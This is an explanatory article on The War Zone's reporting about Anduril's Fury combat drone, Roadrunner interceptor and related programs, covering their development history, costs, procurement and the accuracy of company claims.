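# Tyler Rogoway and The War Zone on Anduril's Autonomous Weapons and Drones

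## Who wrote The War Zone's reporting on Anduril, and what view does Rogoway bring to it?

Tyler Rogoway is a defense journalist and the founder and editor-in-chief of The War Zone (TWZ), a news site about military technology. The site has closely followed Anduril Industries, an American company that makes weapons that can operate largely without a person steering them. Its products include Fury, a jet-powered combat drone; Roadrunner, an interceptor that can wait in the air for a target and return to land if it doesn't strike; the Ghost Shark and Dive-LD undersea vehicles; and Lattice, the software that links and directs such machines. Rogoway co-wrote the site's long 2023 feature on Fury, but colleagues wrote most of its other Anduril coverage, which may not reflect his own views.

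### Rogoway and his staff

Before The War Zone, Rogoway created Foxtrot Alpha, a defense site within Gawker Media's car blog Jalopnik. He then moved to The Drive, Time Inc.'s car site, to cover defense and aviation, Adweek reported. The War Zone began in 2016 in partnership with The Drive and has operated separately since January 2024, according to its *About TWZ* page. Both sites now belong to the media company Recurrent Ventures.

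The War Zone has always had a tiny staff. Three years after the launch, Rogoway wrote in *Letter From The Editor About An Exciting New Phase* that he and Joseph Trevithick were its entire content staff. In his fifth-anniversary letter, he described Trevithick, by then deputy editor, as "supporting virtually every piece of content we publish." Thomas Newdick, a former editor of the magazine AirForces Monthly, joined in August 2020, as Rogoway announced in *Defense Journalist Thomas Newdick Has Touched Down At The War Zone* (2020). The masthead in The War Zone's *The Team* also lists Howard Altman, formerly of Military Times, and a social media editor.

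Rogoway leads the team that assigns and edits the stories, so he is involved in every one, but he does not write them all. He and Trevithick share the byline of The War Zone's *The Rise Of Fury*, from September 2023, and the independent *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* credits both, Trevithick first. Trevithick alone signed the main reports on Roadrunner, Ghost Shark and Barracuda, a family of low-cost cruise missiles. He also covered Fury's ground tests in May 2025 and its first flight that October. Newdick wrote Fury reports in September 2026.

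Rogoway was interested in combat drones before Anduril existed, and he still reports on them himself, including those of Anduril's competitors. His October 3, 2026 article *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* covered the first flight of a rival design.

### Anduril's business model

Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf and others founded Anduril in 2017. Stephens recalled in Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal* that he and Luckey had talked for years about a defense company that would develop products in-house, without waiting for a Pentagon contract, and sell them off the shelf.

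Defense contractors usually take less financial risk than Anduril does. Scott Bledsoe, then president of Blue Force Technologies, the small firm that designed Fury, told The War Zone in 2021 that large manufacturers with many cost-reimbursable contracts can charge their own research to the government. Anduril spends investors' money first and seeks orders afterwards. It had raised more than $6 billion by April 2026, according to Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*, and expected about $4.3 billion in revenue that year, about $1 billion in losses, and no profit until 2030.

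Investors have been patient with Anduril, and large orders have begun to arrive. Popa (2026), in *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*, put the company's value at $61 billion in July 2026. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*, noted that Anduril had won the Air Force's combat drone contract weeks earlier. In October, Udinmwen (2026), in *Anduril bets $3.7 billion on a giant submarine factory*, reported a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion.

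A company that pays for development up front needs customers to buy soon and in large quantities. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, made roughly this point in 2023 when he told The War Zone that the value of such systems is "only returned when you get to hyperscale."

### Terms

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is the US Air Force's program for uncrewed jets that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force originally planned for at least 1,000, two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s. Fury is Anduril's entry. The Air Force designated the prototype YFQ-44A and the production aircraft FQ-44.

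An "attritable" aircraft is cheap enough to risk losing in combat but capable enough to be useful there. Andrew Van Timmeren, a former F-22 pilot who worked on Fury at Blue Force and then at Anduril, put the range at $2 million to $20 million per aircraft. That tenfold range leaves the term loosely defined, and the Air Force has since increasingly used the word "affordable" instead, which Trevithick and Rogoway found equally vague.

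Flight autonomy flies the vehicle, while mission autonomy determines how to carry out an assigned task, such as which aircraft in a group should attack a radar and which should jam it. A buyer can get the aircraft and the mission software from different companies.

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if a person supervises and can intervene. Writers on this subject use these phrases inconsistently. In 2016, for example, Rogoway reserved "man-in-the-loop" for aircraft that a person flies remotely using a screen, such as the Predator drone, and called a drone "semi-autonomous" if it flew itself but needed a person's permission for key decisions. Under the definitions above, a drone that needs permission to attack has a human in the loop for that attack.

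### The missing combat drones

Those 2016 definitions come from *The Alarming Case of the USAF's Mysteriously Missing Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles*, the essay in The War Zone where Rogoway made his case at length. He defined an unmanned combat air vehicle, or UCAV, as a stealthy flying wing about the size of a fighter that could strike targets deep inside defended airspace and coordinate with other UCAVs. He asked why the Air Force seemed to have none when it was interested in drones for nearly every other purpose.

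He argued that the technology already worked. Boeing and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had flown two small demonstrators, called X-45As, from 2002. On the program's 50th test flight, a simulated enemy radar switched on without warning. The two aircraft classified the threat and worked out a plan based on their positions, weapons and fuel. One of them turned toward the radar, requested permission to attack from the operator on the ground, and destroyed the simulated site after the operator approved. The test was impressive for 2005, but it involved two aircraft against simulated defenses, and Rogoway extrapolated from it to swarms of dozens or hundreds.

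His economic case was that four to six UCAVs might cost as much as one stealth fighter, a ratio he said people had "floated," without saying who. They would also fly two to four times as far as a crewed fighter. The F-35A's combat radius is only about 590 miles, so it would need tankers or bases within reach of enemy missiles. Crewed fighters fly mostly to keep their pilots in practice, so UCAVs could spend most of their time in a hangar. Later Air Force plans support this last argument. When the service chose a base for its first CCA unit in 2025, it said the aircraft would fly minimally and need far fewer people.

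The Air Force quit a joint UCAV program with the Navy in 2006 without replacing it, and in 2012 it canceled a more modest project, the MQ-X. Lieutenant General Larry James said the service could upgrade its existing Reaper drones and wanted to see what the Navy came up with. Rogoway found this official explanation almost laughable and preferred two others. He thought the Air Force might have had a small secret fleet of UCAVs. A stealthy reconnaissance drone had turned up in Afghanistan in 2007, and a year later the service retired its F-117 stealth bomber without complaint, though the plane had no known successor. Or a service run by fighter pilots might have been protecting piloted aircraft, including the F-35.

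Rogoway concluded that the country was worse defended than it should have been whether the Air Force had hidden the aircraft or neglected to build them, since a hidden fleet would be small and would leave Congress buying the wrong things. His argument is hard to disprove because he treats the absence of aircraft as evidence of either secrecy or neglect. He barely considers the more ordinary possibility that the Air Force had weighed the idea and spent its money elsewhere.

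Rogoway's last argument was that delay was dangerous. In 2016, he wrote that the United States was ahead and that the Russian and Chinese programs were fairly immature. But he expected them to improve and warned that even inferior drones could be deadly in large numbers, so he thought America had "a grand but limited window of opportunity." He also claimed, without offering evidence, that its rivals would worry less about the morality of robotic warfare.

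He did not worry much about it himself. He argued that waiting for human approval slows a swarm down, and that in a war with a near-equal power a mistaken strike would be "the last thing we will be worrying about." He pointed out that cruise missiles already fly to their targets unsupervised, and that some use image matching to recognize them. That comparison is fair for fixed targets that people picked beforehand, but weaker for the case that excited him most, in which a swarm searches a free-fire zone and selects its own targets.

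### The warning in 2023, and an objection

The War Zone returned to the theme in September 2019 with a story by Trevithick and Rogoway, under a headline describing future air combat dominated by drones and missile-armed bombers rather than a new generation of fighters. Four years later, in *The Rise Of Fury*, the two wrote that the military had for years left such drones to experimentation, "at least publicly," and that the site had long called attention to this. They warned that failing to move as fast as possible "could prove very problematic," and cited war games in which cheap networked drones could change the outcome of a fight over Taiwan.

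Since 2016, the Air Force had announced its 1,000 CCAs, so the complaint was now about pace. Trevithick and Rogoway also wrote that China, which the essay had described as well behind, was approaching parity and perhaps moving faster in some respects. They made that claim in one sentence, without figures.

The Air Force's CCA program is much closer to a robotic wingman, a drone that a fighter pilot directs from the cockpit, than to the autonomous swarm Rogoway had asked for. He spent a chapter of the 2016 essay on such drones and judged them useful but "no replacement for an autonomous swarm, not even close."

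The best objection to arguments based on speed is that an air force can buy aircraft faster than it can learn to use them. Colonel Derek Brannon, who heads the Marine Corps group that plans its future aviation, said in spring 2025 that flying Collaborative Combat Aircraft close to crewed aircraft without a collision remained a major challenge. Trevithick reported this in The War Zone's *Our First Look At The YFQ-44A 'Fighter Drone' Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2025) and added that the services had yet to settle even the basics of how to operate and sustain the drones. In a July 2024 report on Michigan Public, the scholar Jacquelyn Schneider raised a different problem, that weapons soon lose their value if they cannot easily be modified.

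Rogoway had answered Schneider's point before she made it, by calling for short-lived aircraft built in frequent batches, with software that carries over from one design to the next. Brose proposed much the same in 2023. Brannon's point is harder to answer. It is a reason to build a few prototypes quickly, so that crews have something to practice with, but to be slow about ordering hundreds.

The warning also helps Anduril sell drones. In December 2024, Brose told a House committee on China that America's defense industry had "failed to keep pace" (*Opening Statement of Christian Brose*). He may well be right, but the evidence for how fast China is moving ought to come from sources that don't sell drones.

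### How the site gets its information

The War Zone's *Editorial Standards* commits the staff to using on-the-record sources wherever possible, linking to open-source material, labeling substantive changes, and disclosing when a company pays for travel. The Anduril stories are a better guide than these promises to what the methods can achieve.

*The Rise Of Fury*, by Trevithick and Rogoway, relies mostly on two and a half years of interviews with executives at Blue Force and then at Anduril, which bought the smaller firm in September 2023. Rogoway also interviews Anduril's rivals, and in November 2020 he published an interview on The War Zone with a Northrop Grumman vice president about stealthy autonomous drones. Interviews can establish what a company intended on a given date, but not that the aircraft will perform, and in 2023 no Fury had flown. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets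 and Missiles* now gives Blue Force's goals for length, wingspan, speed and ceiling as estimates, and lists the feature first among its sources.

Old interviews make it possible to check new claims. After Fury's first flight, an Anduril executive said the company had gone from "clean-sheet design to wheels-up" in 556 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Counting back from October 2025 gives the spring of 2024, about when the Air Force chose Anduril to build prototypes. But Trevithick and Rogoway had reported that Fury's design took shape well before 2022, so the 556-day figure is accurate only if Anduril counts its prototype as a new design.

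Company media calls are weaker sources because every outlet hears the same thing. The War Zone's *Anduril's YFQ-44 Fury 'Fighter' Drone Has Flown (Updated)* reports that an Anduril vice president told TWZ and other outlets before the flight that several aircraft were in ground testing. That is useful, but nobody on the call could verify it. When Anduril unveiled Roadrunner, publications with advance access reported that the company was not allowed to name its customer. 404 Media found in around 25 seconds that the customer was US Special Operations Command, which had paid more than ten million dollars.

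Budget and procurement documents are useful to the site here because they can show who is paying, how much and for what, whether or not an executive is free to talk. They don't show whether the weapon works, and a budget request doesn't mean that an order has been placed.

At a 2022 Air Force conference, Blue Force displayed a picture of Fury carrying air-to-air missiles, although it was still selling the plane as a training aircraft. Van Timmeren would not discuss it. A year later, Anduril was openly pitching a combat aircraft. The picture was good evidence that the company wanted to build an armed version, but it didn't show that anyone had built one.

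Photographs can settle whether an aircraft exists and has flown, but they are much less help with what is inside. When a reader's pictures from Victorville, California, showed Fury in the air beside two chase planes, Trevithick reported the flight in *Anduril's YFQ-44 Fury "Fighter" Drone Has Flown* while still waiting to hear from the company. From the Air Force's first photographs of the prototype, in May 2025, he picked out an apparent camera on the nose and suggested that an infrared sensor could go in the same spot. Anduril declined to give details, and he kept the word "possibly" in his sentence. Photographs also could not have shown how much of the first flight the software handled.

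Because the staff publish early, they revise stories after posting them. Rogoway's Talon Blue story went up at 1:59 p.m. and carried an update stamp of 2:31 p.m. Readers can see from the stamp when the page changed, but they need an editors' note to learn what changed. The editors' standards require a note for substantive changes but not for added supporting evidence.

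## How did Fury turn from a training drone into a combat aircraft?

Fury began as a reconnaissance drone called Grackle. Blue Force Technologies, a small North Carolina company that made carbon-fiber aircraft structures, came up with the fighter-like design in the late 2010s and meant it to fly close to the ground. The company pitched it to the Air Force, including General Mike Holmes, who oversaw the service's future requirements and later most of its combat aircraft. The officers said they had no formal requirement for such a drone but that the company should keep going. Afterwards, someone from the briefing took the company's team aside and asked whether they had looked at adversary air, which means playing the enemy in pilot training.

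This story depends on the word of Andrew Van Timmeren, the former F-22 pilot, who told it to The War Zone for *The Rise Of Fury*. But the suggestion was good. Contractors who play the enemy mostly fly old fighters and business jets, which are expensive to run and can't imitate a modern stealth aircraft. Blue Force estimated that the Air Force needed around 100,000 adversary sorties a year. Squadrons often have to use their own pilots to play the enemy, and the pilots learn little from it.

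Grackle became REDmedium and then Fury. Blue Force funded the first work in 2019 and 2020 with its own profits and small contracts from AFWERX, the Air Force's technology incubator. In March 2022, AFWERX agreed to a larger deal that started at $9 million and could grow to $50 million. The Air Force Research Laboratory added a contract that month under Bandit, a program to give pilots a drone that looked and flew like a stealth fighter.

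Blue Force had not yet built an aircraft, but it had an "iron bird," a welded steel frame fitted with real actuators and other systems and wired to computers so engineers could test how the parts worked together. The company chose an engine in June 2022, and in January 2023 it announced a successful ground test of part of the propulsion system. That May, with Fury still unbuilt, Blue Force's ground station sent commands to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and the jet turned as Fury would have.

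The numbers that circulated in 2023 were therefore design targets:

- about 20 feet long, with a 17-foot wingspan, roughly half the size of an F-16
- a maximum takeoff weight of around 5,000 pounds
- a top speed of about Mach 0.95, just below the speed of sound, and a ceiling of 50,000 feet
- turns of up to +9 g and −3 g for short periods, and 4.5 g sustained at around 20,000 feet

The engine was a Williams FJ44, from a family that powers business jets, so spare parts and mechanics would be easy to find. Fury was supposed to carry up to 400 pounds of radar, infrared sensors or jamming equipment inside the airframe. Van Timmeren said in September 2023 that the size and performance goals hadn't changed.

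### What an hour of Fury was supposed to cost

Bledsoe, Blue Force's president, said in 2021 that he was aiming for Fury to cost less than $5,000 per flight hour. Trevithick and Rogoway compared this with about $36,000 for an F-35A, roughly twice the F-35A's cost for an F-22, and about four times Fury's cost for an F-16. At those rates, one F-35A hour would cost as much as about seven Fury hours, which fits Van Timmeren's estimate that five to ten Furies could fly for the hourly cost of one F-35.

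Bledsoe also argued that Fury would spend more of each flight in mock combat. A typical contractor jet fought for 20 minutes of a 1.2-hour flight, or about 28 percent. Fury would stay up for a little over four hours. Farther from base, it would fight for two 40-minute periods, or about a third of the flight. Closer in, he expected to fit a third period, which would raise the share to nearly half. Most of the saving would still have to come from the low hourly cost. At $5,000 an hour, a four-hour sortie would cost $20,000, the same as about 33 minutes in an F-35A.

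These figures were estimates for an aircraft that had never flown, and Trevithick and Rogoway warned that the hourly cost might have risen since 2021. Hourly cost also matters much less for a combat drone. A training aircraft flies constantly, so its hourly cost determines whether anyone buys it. The Air Force plans to fly its CCAs very little in peacetime, so their purchase price matters most. The companies were vaguer about that price. Van Timmeren expected it to be toward the low end of his $2 million to $20 million range, and neither Blue Force nor Anduril would name a specific target.

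### The turn to combat

The Air Force created the demand that Grackle had lacked. In 2022 it announced a plan for at least 1,000 CCAs. That total depended on the assumption of two drones for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35As, and the future fighter was still in development. But 1,000 aircraft was an enormous number for a company of about 90 people whose best prospect had been a training contract.

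Blue Force had started to move toward a combat role for Fury before Anduril bought the company. In 2022, it displayed a picture of Fury armed with missiles. When it announced the January 2023 engine test, it mentioned other missions, and the accompanying image carried the made-up designation "YFQ-XX," in the style of a prototype fighter drone. Trevithick and Rogoway had been asking the company about other roles since their earliest interviews.

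Anduril announced the purchase on September 7, 2023, and Fury's new website described the aircraft as a "multi-mission platform." Brose still saw a place for it in training, but he also talked about offensive uses and moving ahead before the government had settled its requirements. Van Timmeren was pleased that Anduril would pay to get the aircraft flying sooner.

### From selection to production

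The U.S. Air Force says that on April 24, 2024, it chose Anduril and General Atomics, a long-established drone maker, to build prototypes. The two companies beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Both designs had passed their critical design review by November 2024, according to Janes, and construction began soon afterwards. In 2025 Jason Levin, an Anduril senior vice president, told Janes that Fury was on schedule to fly that summer.

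Fury first flew on October 31, slightly later than Anduril had planned. Anduril attributed the delay to wanting the aircraft to fly itself from the first takeoff, which is harder than having a pilot steer it remotely. In September, another vice president had insisted that the company was still well ahead of the Air Force's schedule. The Secretary of the Air Force had hoped for a flight in mid-October, Trevithick reported, and a government shutdown was under way by then.

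On June 17, 2026, the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, four months early. It had reopened the competition to all five original bidders but stayed with General Atomics and Anduril, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Northrop Grumman, which had paid for its own aircraft, won no contract in this round, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026).

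Together, the two companies are to deliver at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The contracts cover three lots, and the Air Force hasn't disclosed how it will divide them. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the program, described 150 as a lower limit in DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* still includes the ambition of about 1,000 aircraft, but nobody has ordered that many.

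The Air Force keeps the price secret. Helfrich said only that it met or beat the goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, which Air & Space Forces Magazine translated as less than roughly $30 million per aircraft. The price could therefore fall within Van Timmeren's range of $2 million to $20 million or exceed the top of that range by up to half. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production*, reported that the service had asked for nearly $1 billion to begin buying the drones in fiscal 2027. If all of it went to airframes, that would pay for about 33 aircraft at $30 million each, or 50 at $20 million.

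Anduril started its production line before it had the order, and for three months it risked the Air Force choosing only General Atomics. It planned to build about 50 Furies a year at first at Arsenal-1, its factory near Columbus, Ohio, and up to 150 with additional shifts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). The company wouldn't say how many it had built. It stressed that capacity isn't the same as orders in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of 'Fury' Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*. Its announcement after the award, which appeared as COTS Journal's *Anduril Wins Production Contract for U.S. Air Force CCA Program* (2026), was less careful, giving the line's capacity as 150 a year "in its current configuration" without mentioning the extra shifts.

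At fifty aircraft a year, a single shift could build all 150 that the Air Force has promised to buy from both companies in three years. That rate is still far below the "hyperscale" production Brose talked about in 2023, when he complained that the defense industry could make only a little over 500 of one type of cruise missile a year, at $1.3 million each, while Tesla made 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week. A fighter-sized drone is harder to build than a missile, but even at full capacity Anduril would build fewer than a third as many aircraft a year as the industry could build of that missile.

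By September 2026, Fury was flying in formation with F-35s, but Newdick (2026) reported in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* that Anduril was still working toward a true demonstration of teamwork between the drone and a crewed jet. Formation flying shows that the two can share airspace safely, which matters because the risk of collisions greatly worried Colonel Brannon of the Marine Corps, but it doesn't require the pilot to direct the drone. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury from the cockpit, Trevithick (2026) reported in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*.

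The same week as the F-35 news, new pictures showed Fury with air-to-ground weapons. Newdick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions*, took them as a sign that production aircraft might be able to strike ground targets, and D'Urso (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*, also saw the drone moving beyond its original air-to-air job. A fit check shows only that a weapon physically fits on the aircraft, and later tests determine whether it can be released safely and hit a target. According to FlightGlobal, the Air Force's priority for the first generation of CCAs is air combat, with ground attack expected on later versions, so Anduril may again be ahead of its customer's plans.

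### Which of the 2023 expectations held?

The biggest prediction came true. Trevithick and Rogoway expected the Air Force to want aircraft like Fury in large numbers, and thought new manufacturers might break into a business that a few established companies controlled. Anduril says it is the first new company to win a fighter program since the 1970s. Brose's promise that the government could put someone else's mission software on Fury also held. In February 2026, the aircraft flew with two companies' software on one flight, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026).

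Van Timmeren wanted an aircraft that could use short runways and needed little support on the ground. Anduril says that in an exercise with the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, a small crew with only days of training launched, recovered and relaunched Furies without the facilities of a large base. This is the company's account, but the Air Force unit was there and could contradict it.

On the day of the first flight, Levin said that within a year Anduril would fire a weapon from Fury, fly it with crewed fighters, fly several together under mission autonomy and operate away from test sites. Anduril had done the first two by September 2026.

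Fury's training role has faded. Brose thought a combat-capable Fury might play the enemy in peacetime, and perhaps one will, but the 2026 contracts are for combat aircraft. So nobody has tested the figure of $5,000 per flight hour in adversary training, the business it was meant for. Anduril now says the FQ-44 can keep up with crewed fighters and has a much larger combat radius, but gives no figures for either. The 2023 numbers, which are still targets, remain the most detailed ones in public.

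### Did Anduril really start from a clean sheet?

Anduril said the aircraft went from "clean-sheet design" to first flight in 556 days, and claimed that no other major fighter program in recent times had moved as fast. The announcement, reprinted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype*, doesn't mention Blue Force. A clean-sheet design starts from a blank page instead of an existing aircraft, and some readers took the phrase literally. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Begins Flight Testing for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the investment firm DFJ Growth, explains it as "no reuse of existing airframe, product, or codebase."

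That is inconsistent with the history. Before Anduril owned any of the work, Blue Force had settled Fury's general shape, picked an engine, tested part of the propulsion system on the ground and simulated the handling in a real jet. Brose himself told The War Zone in 2023 that Blue Force had been working on Fury for four years and was "well ahead of most of industry, to include Anduril." Anduril entered the CCA competition with Fury, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. On the day of the first flight, while other outlets were repeating the 556-day figure, Trevithick reminded readers that Fury's history went back to the late 2010s.

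Anduril's later announcements show that it was counting from the Air Force's prototype award. In February 2026 it wrote that the Air Force had selected it to build prototypes in April 2024 and that it "achieved semi-autonomous flight 556 days later." From April 24, 2024, to October 31, 2025, is 555 days, or 556 if both dates count. The June 2026 announcement also starts its timeline with the award. Anduril therefore treats the Air Force prototype as the new aircraft. Cushman (2025), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*, gave the figure as 556 days after "development began," which is more accurate than "clean sheet" but still leaves out Blue Force.

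The time to first flight varies greatly with the starting point. Anduril bought Blue Force 785 days before the flight. The Air Force contracts of March 2022 came more than three and a half years before it, and the first funded work came about six years before it.

In Anduril's defense, it could have kept the drone's name and outline and still redesigned most of what is inside, since an aircraft that has to carry missiles needs more than a training drone does. Particle.news' *Anduril Starts Production of Fury Combat Drone at New Ohio Factory* mentions aluminum parts, whereas Blue Force had meant to build Fury mostly from carbon fiber. That page is an aggregator's summary and therefore weak evidence, but if it's right, Anduril changed a good part of the structure. Cushman's report adds that Anduril credited its pace to a simple design and to sharing its design files with the Air Force. None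 of this makes Fury a clean-sheet design, but it would support the more modest claim that Anduril turned an advanced paper design into a flying prototype in about a year and a half, which is still impressive.

### Fury and its rival

A simpler problem with the claim to a speed record is that General Atomics was faster. The Air Force chose both companies on the same day. On August 27, 2025, it announced the first flight of General Atomics' YFQ-42A in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025). By Anduril's way of counting, General Atomics took at most 490 days, more than two months less than Anduril's 556.

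General Atomics also understated how long its aircraft took to develop. Its president said the partners had built and flown it "in just over a year," according to Calibre Defence's *Anduril's YFQ-44A takes flight*, though 16 months had passed since the award. By 2023, before the award, the company already had an Air Force contract to demonstrate Gambit, a family of drones built around a common chassis.

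Since then Anduril has been ahead on weapons. In February 2026, the Air Force released a picture of Fury carrying an inert air-to-air missile, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Now Flying With AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Fury fired a live one in July. At that point, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, nobody outside the program had seen the YFQ-42A carry any weapon, although the Air Force and General Atomics expected it to fire one later in the year.

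Fury's lead comes partly from its design. It carries its missiles externally, while the YFQ-42A carries them in internal bays, and FlightGlobal pointed out that this could make fitting weapons very different for each. Missiles under the wings are simpler to install and test but easier for radar to see. Fury's layout may be left over from its original role, since a training drone needs room inside for sensors and jammers but not for missiles. Anduril presents the layout as a deliberate choice that keeps the aircraft simple.

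General Atomics also had the worse accident. One of its prototypes crashed shortly after takeoff in California in April 2026, and the company stopped flying the type for about six weeks, until it had a software fix. Helfrich said the crash played no part in the decision to buy both aircraft. It is still a good argument for buying both, because if the Air Force had relied on that design alone, it would have had no drones of this kind to fly during the pause. Trevithick wrote in June that a split purchase lowers the risk and gives the service two quite different aircraft to experiment with.

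By September the two aircraft were at nearly the same stage again. A week after the news about Fury and the F-35s, Trevithick (2026) reported in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that the FQ-42A was also flying with crewed fighters, though real teaming trials were still to come. The companies are still competing as production begins, and Helfrich said the number of aircraft the Air Force orders will depend partly on how quickly they can deliver them, and at what scale.

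## What do Roadrunner and the undersea drones do, and what do they cost?

The Air Force keeps Fury's price secret, but Anduril has given a rough price for Roadrunner, the interceptor it unveiled in December 2023. Roadrunner is about five feet long, small enough for one person to move, and flies on two turbojets that Anduril developed itself. The Pentagon buys the Roadrunner-M, a version with a high-explosive warhead. It mainly targets drones but can also attack cruise missiles and low-flying crewed aircraft.

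### A Roadrunner sortie

Roadrunner is stored in and launched from a box called a "nest." The nest controls the conditions inside and monitors the aircraft's health, and Anduril designed it to go months without a mechanic's visit, Trevithick reported in TWZ's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover*. A base could therefore spread its nests over a wide area or put them on trucks and ships. One person could launch and manage several Roadrunners.

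When a radar or camera tower detects something in the air, an operator launches Roadrunner, which takes off vertically and flies toward the object at high subsonic speed. Its sensors then give the operator a closer look. If the object is hostile, the operator orders an attack and Roadrunner calculates an intercept path. If it isn't, the operator calls the aircraft back, and it lands upright on four legs that flip down from its base, much like a SpaceX booster. Luckey said it could refuel and take off again within a couple of minutes.

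Brose said Anduril had demonstrated recall and recovery in testing, and Bloomberg watched a demonstration in November 2023. The weapon's main attraction is that it can wait in the air, but Parsch (2025), in *Anduril Roadrunner*, found no public figure for how long it can wait or how far away it can hit a target.

### "Launch without regret"

Brose's slogan was that an operator "can launch without regret." Suppose a base sends ten interceptors after ten suspicious objects, and eight turn out to be false alarms. The base would lose all ten if they were single-use, but only two if they were Roadrunners and the other eight landed safely.

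The savings from reuse depend on the share of false alarms. Raytheon's Coyote Block 2, a jet-powered interceptor that the Army already uses, reportedly costs about $100,000 and doesn't come back. If a Roadrunner costs $300,000, the two lost in the example cost $600,000, while ten Coyotes cost $1 million. But if five of the ten objects are real drones, the lost Roadrunners cost $1.5 million, while the Coyotes still cost $1 million. At these prices, Roadrunner is cheaper only if fewer than a third of launches end in an attack. In a mass raid, nearly every object would be a real drone, so reuse would save almost nothing.

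The example also overstates Roadrunner's advantage, because few commanders would fire ten expensive missiles at ten objects without waiting to identify them. The better argument for Roadrunner is that it saves time, since it can be on its way while the operator is still deciding. Trevithick later pointed out that warship crews had no comparable option except their helicopters.

### What a Roadrunner costs

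In 2023, Luckey put Roadrunner's price "in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars" and expected it to fall as production grew. TWZ compared this with about $400,000 for the latest Stinger, a shoulder-fired short-range missile, and about $5.2 million for a PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor for the Patriot air defense system. At $300,000 each, about 17 Roadrunners would cost as much as one PAC-3 MSE. But Brose stressed that Roadrunner wasn't a replacement for Patriot, so this comparison matters only when an army would otherwise use a Patriot on a cheap drone or cruise missile.

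The October 2024 contract allows a rough check of Luckey's price. The Pentagon agreed to pay $249,978,466 for more than 500 Roadrunner-Ms and an unstated number of Pulsars, Anduril's system for jamming drones, according to *Anduril Awarded $250 Million Air Defense Production Contract*. Each Roadrunner therefore cost less than $500,000, even if the whole sum went to Roadrunners. At $300,000 each, 500 interceptors would cost $150 million, leaving about $100 million for the Pulsars. The contract is consistent with that price, which fits what Luckey said, but also with a price of $400,000, which is not in the "low" hundreds of thousands. In the summer of 2025 Trevithick was still quoting Anduril's old price range, so there was no public evidence yet of the promised fall in price.

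In TWZ's *Anduril’s Roadrunner Drone Hunting Drone Gets Expanded Order From Pentagon*, Rogoway called the order a major win and noted that it was about two and a half times what the Pentagon had previously spent on both systems. Anduril said Roadrunner had been in the field for "Combat Evaluation" since January 2024. Rogoway wrote that the evaluation appeared to have gone well and that the Pentagon clearly found the systems effective enough to want more.

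When he asked Anduril where the systems had been and what they had done there, the company wouldn't say. C4ISRNET (2024) reported that it also refused to name the customer, citing security. Rogoway's inference is reasonable, but it relies almost entirely on the order. Parsch describes the same 500 interceptors as a purchase "for further operational evaluation," which would mean the Pentagon was still undecided.

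### Roadrunner at sea

Rogoway also thought Roadrunner would be extremely useful on ships, and the site had argued for putting drones on American warships. The Navy had good reason to want something cheaper than its missiles. Over 15 months it fired 120 SM-2s and 80 SM-6s at threats from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Trevithick reported in TWZ's *Coyote, Roadrunner Loitering Drone Interceptors To Arm U.S. Navy Destroyers* that an SM-2 costs about $2.5 million and an SM-6 about $4.27 million, which brings the total to roughly $640 million. Some of the drones attacking ships might cost as little as $50,000 each.

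In March 2025, Admiral Daryl Caudle said that destroyers escorting the carrier Gerald R. Ford would deploy with both Roadrunner and Coyote. Photographs from that summer showed new launchers on two of the three destroyers. In TWZ's *Coyote Loitering Drone Interceptors Have Arrived On U.S. Navy Destroyers*, Trevithick found that they clearly resembled the Army's Coyote launchers, but he saw nothing like Roadrunner's nest. The pictures of the third ship were inconclusive. So Coyote, the cheaper of the two, seems to have gone to sea first, and Caudle's announcement alone doesn't show that Roadrunner ever did. On land, US Special Operations Command was the first to field Roadrunner, a Navy spokesman said in *Roadrunner and Coyote* (2025).

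In September 2025, DefenseScoop (2025) reported on Counter NEXT, a counter-drone award involving Anduril and Zone 5, a company that is adapting its low-cost cruise missile into an interceptor. In June 2026, the US government approved an arms package for Kuwait that includes Roadrunner-M, Pulsar and Lattice, according to Janes. The approval allows the sale to go ahead but doesn't mean Kuwait has the interceptors.

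### Cheaper and better than what?

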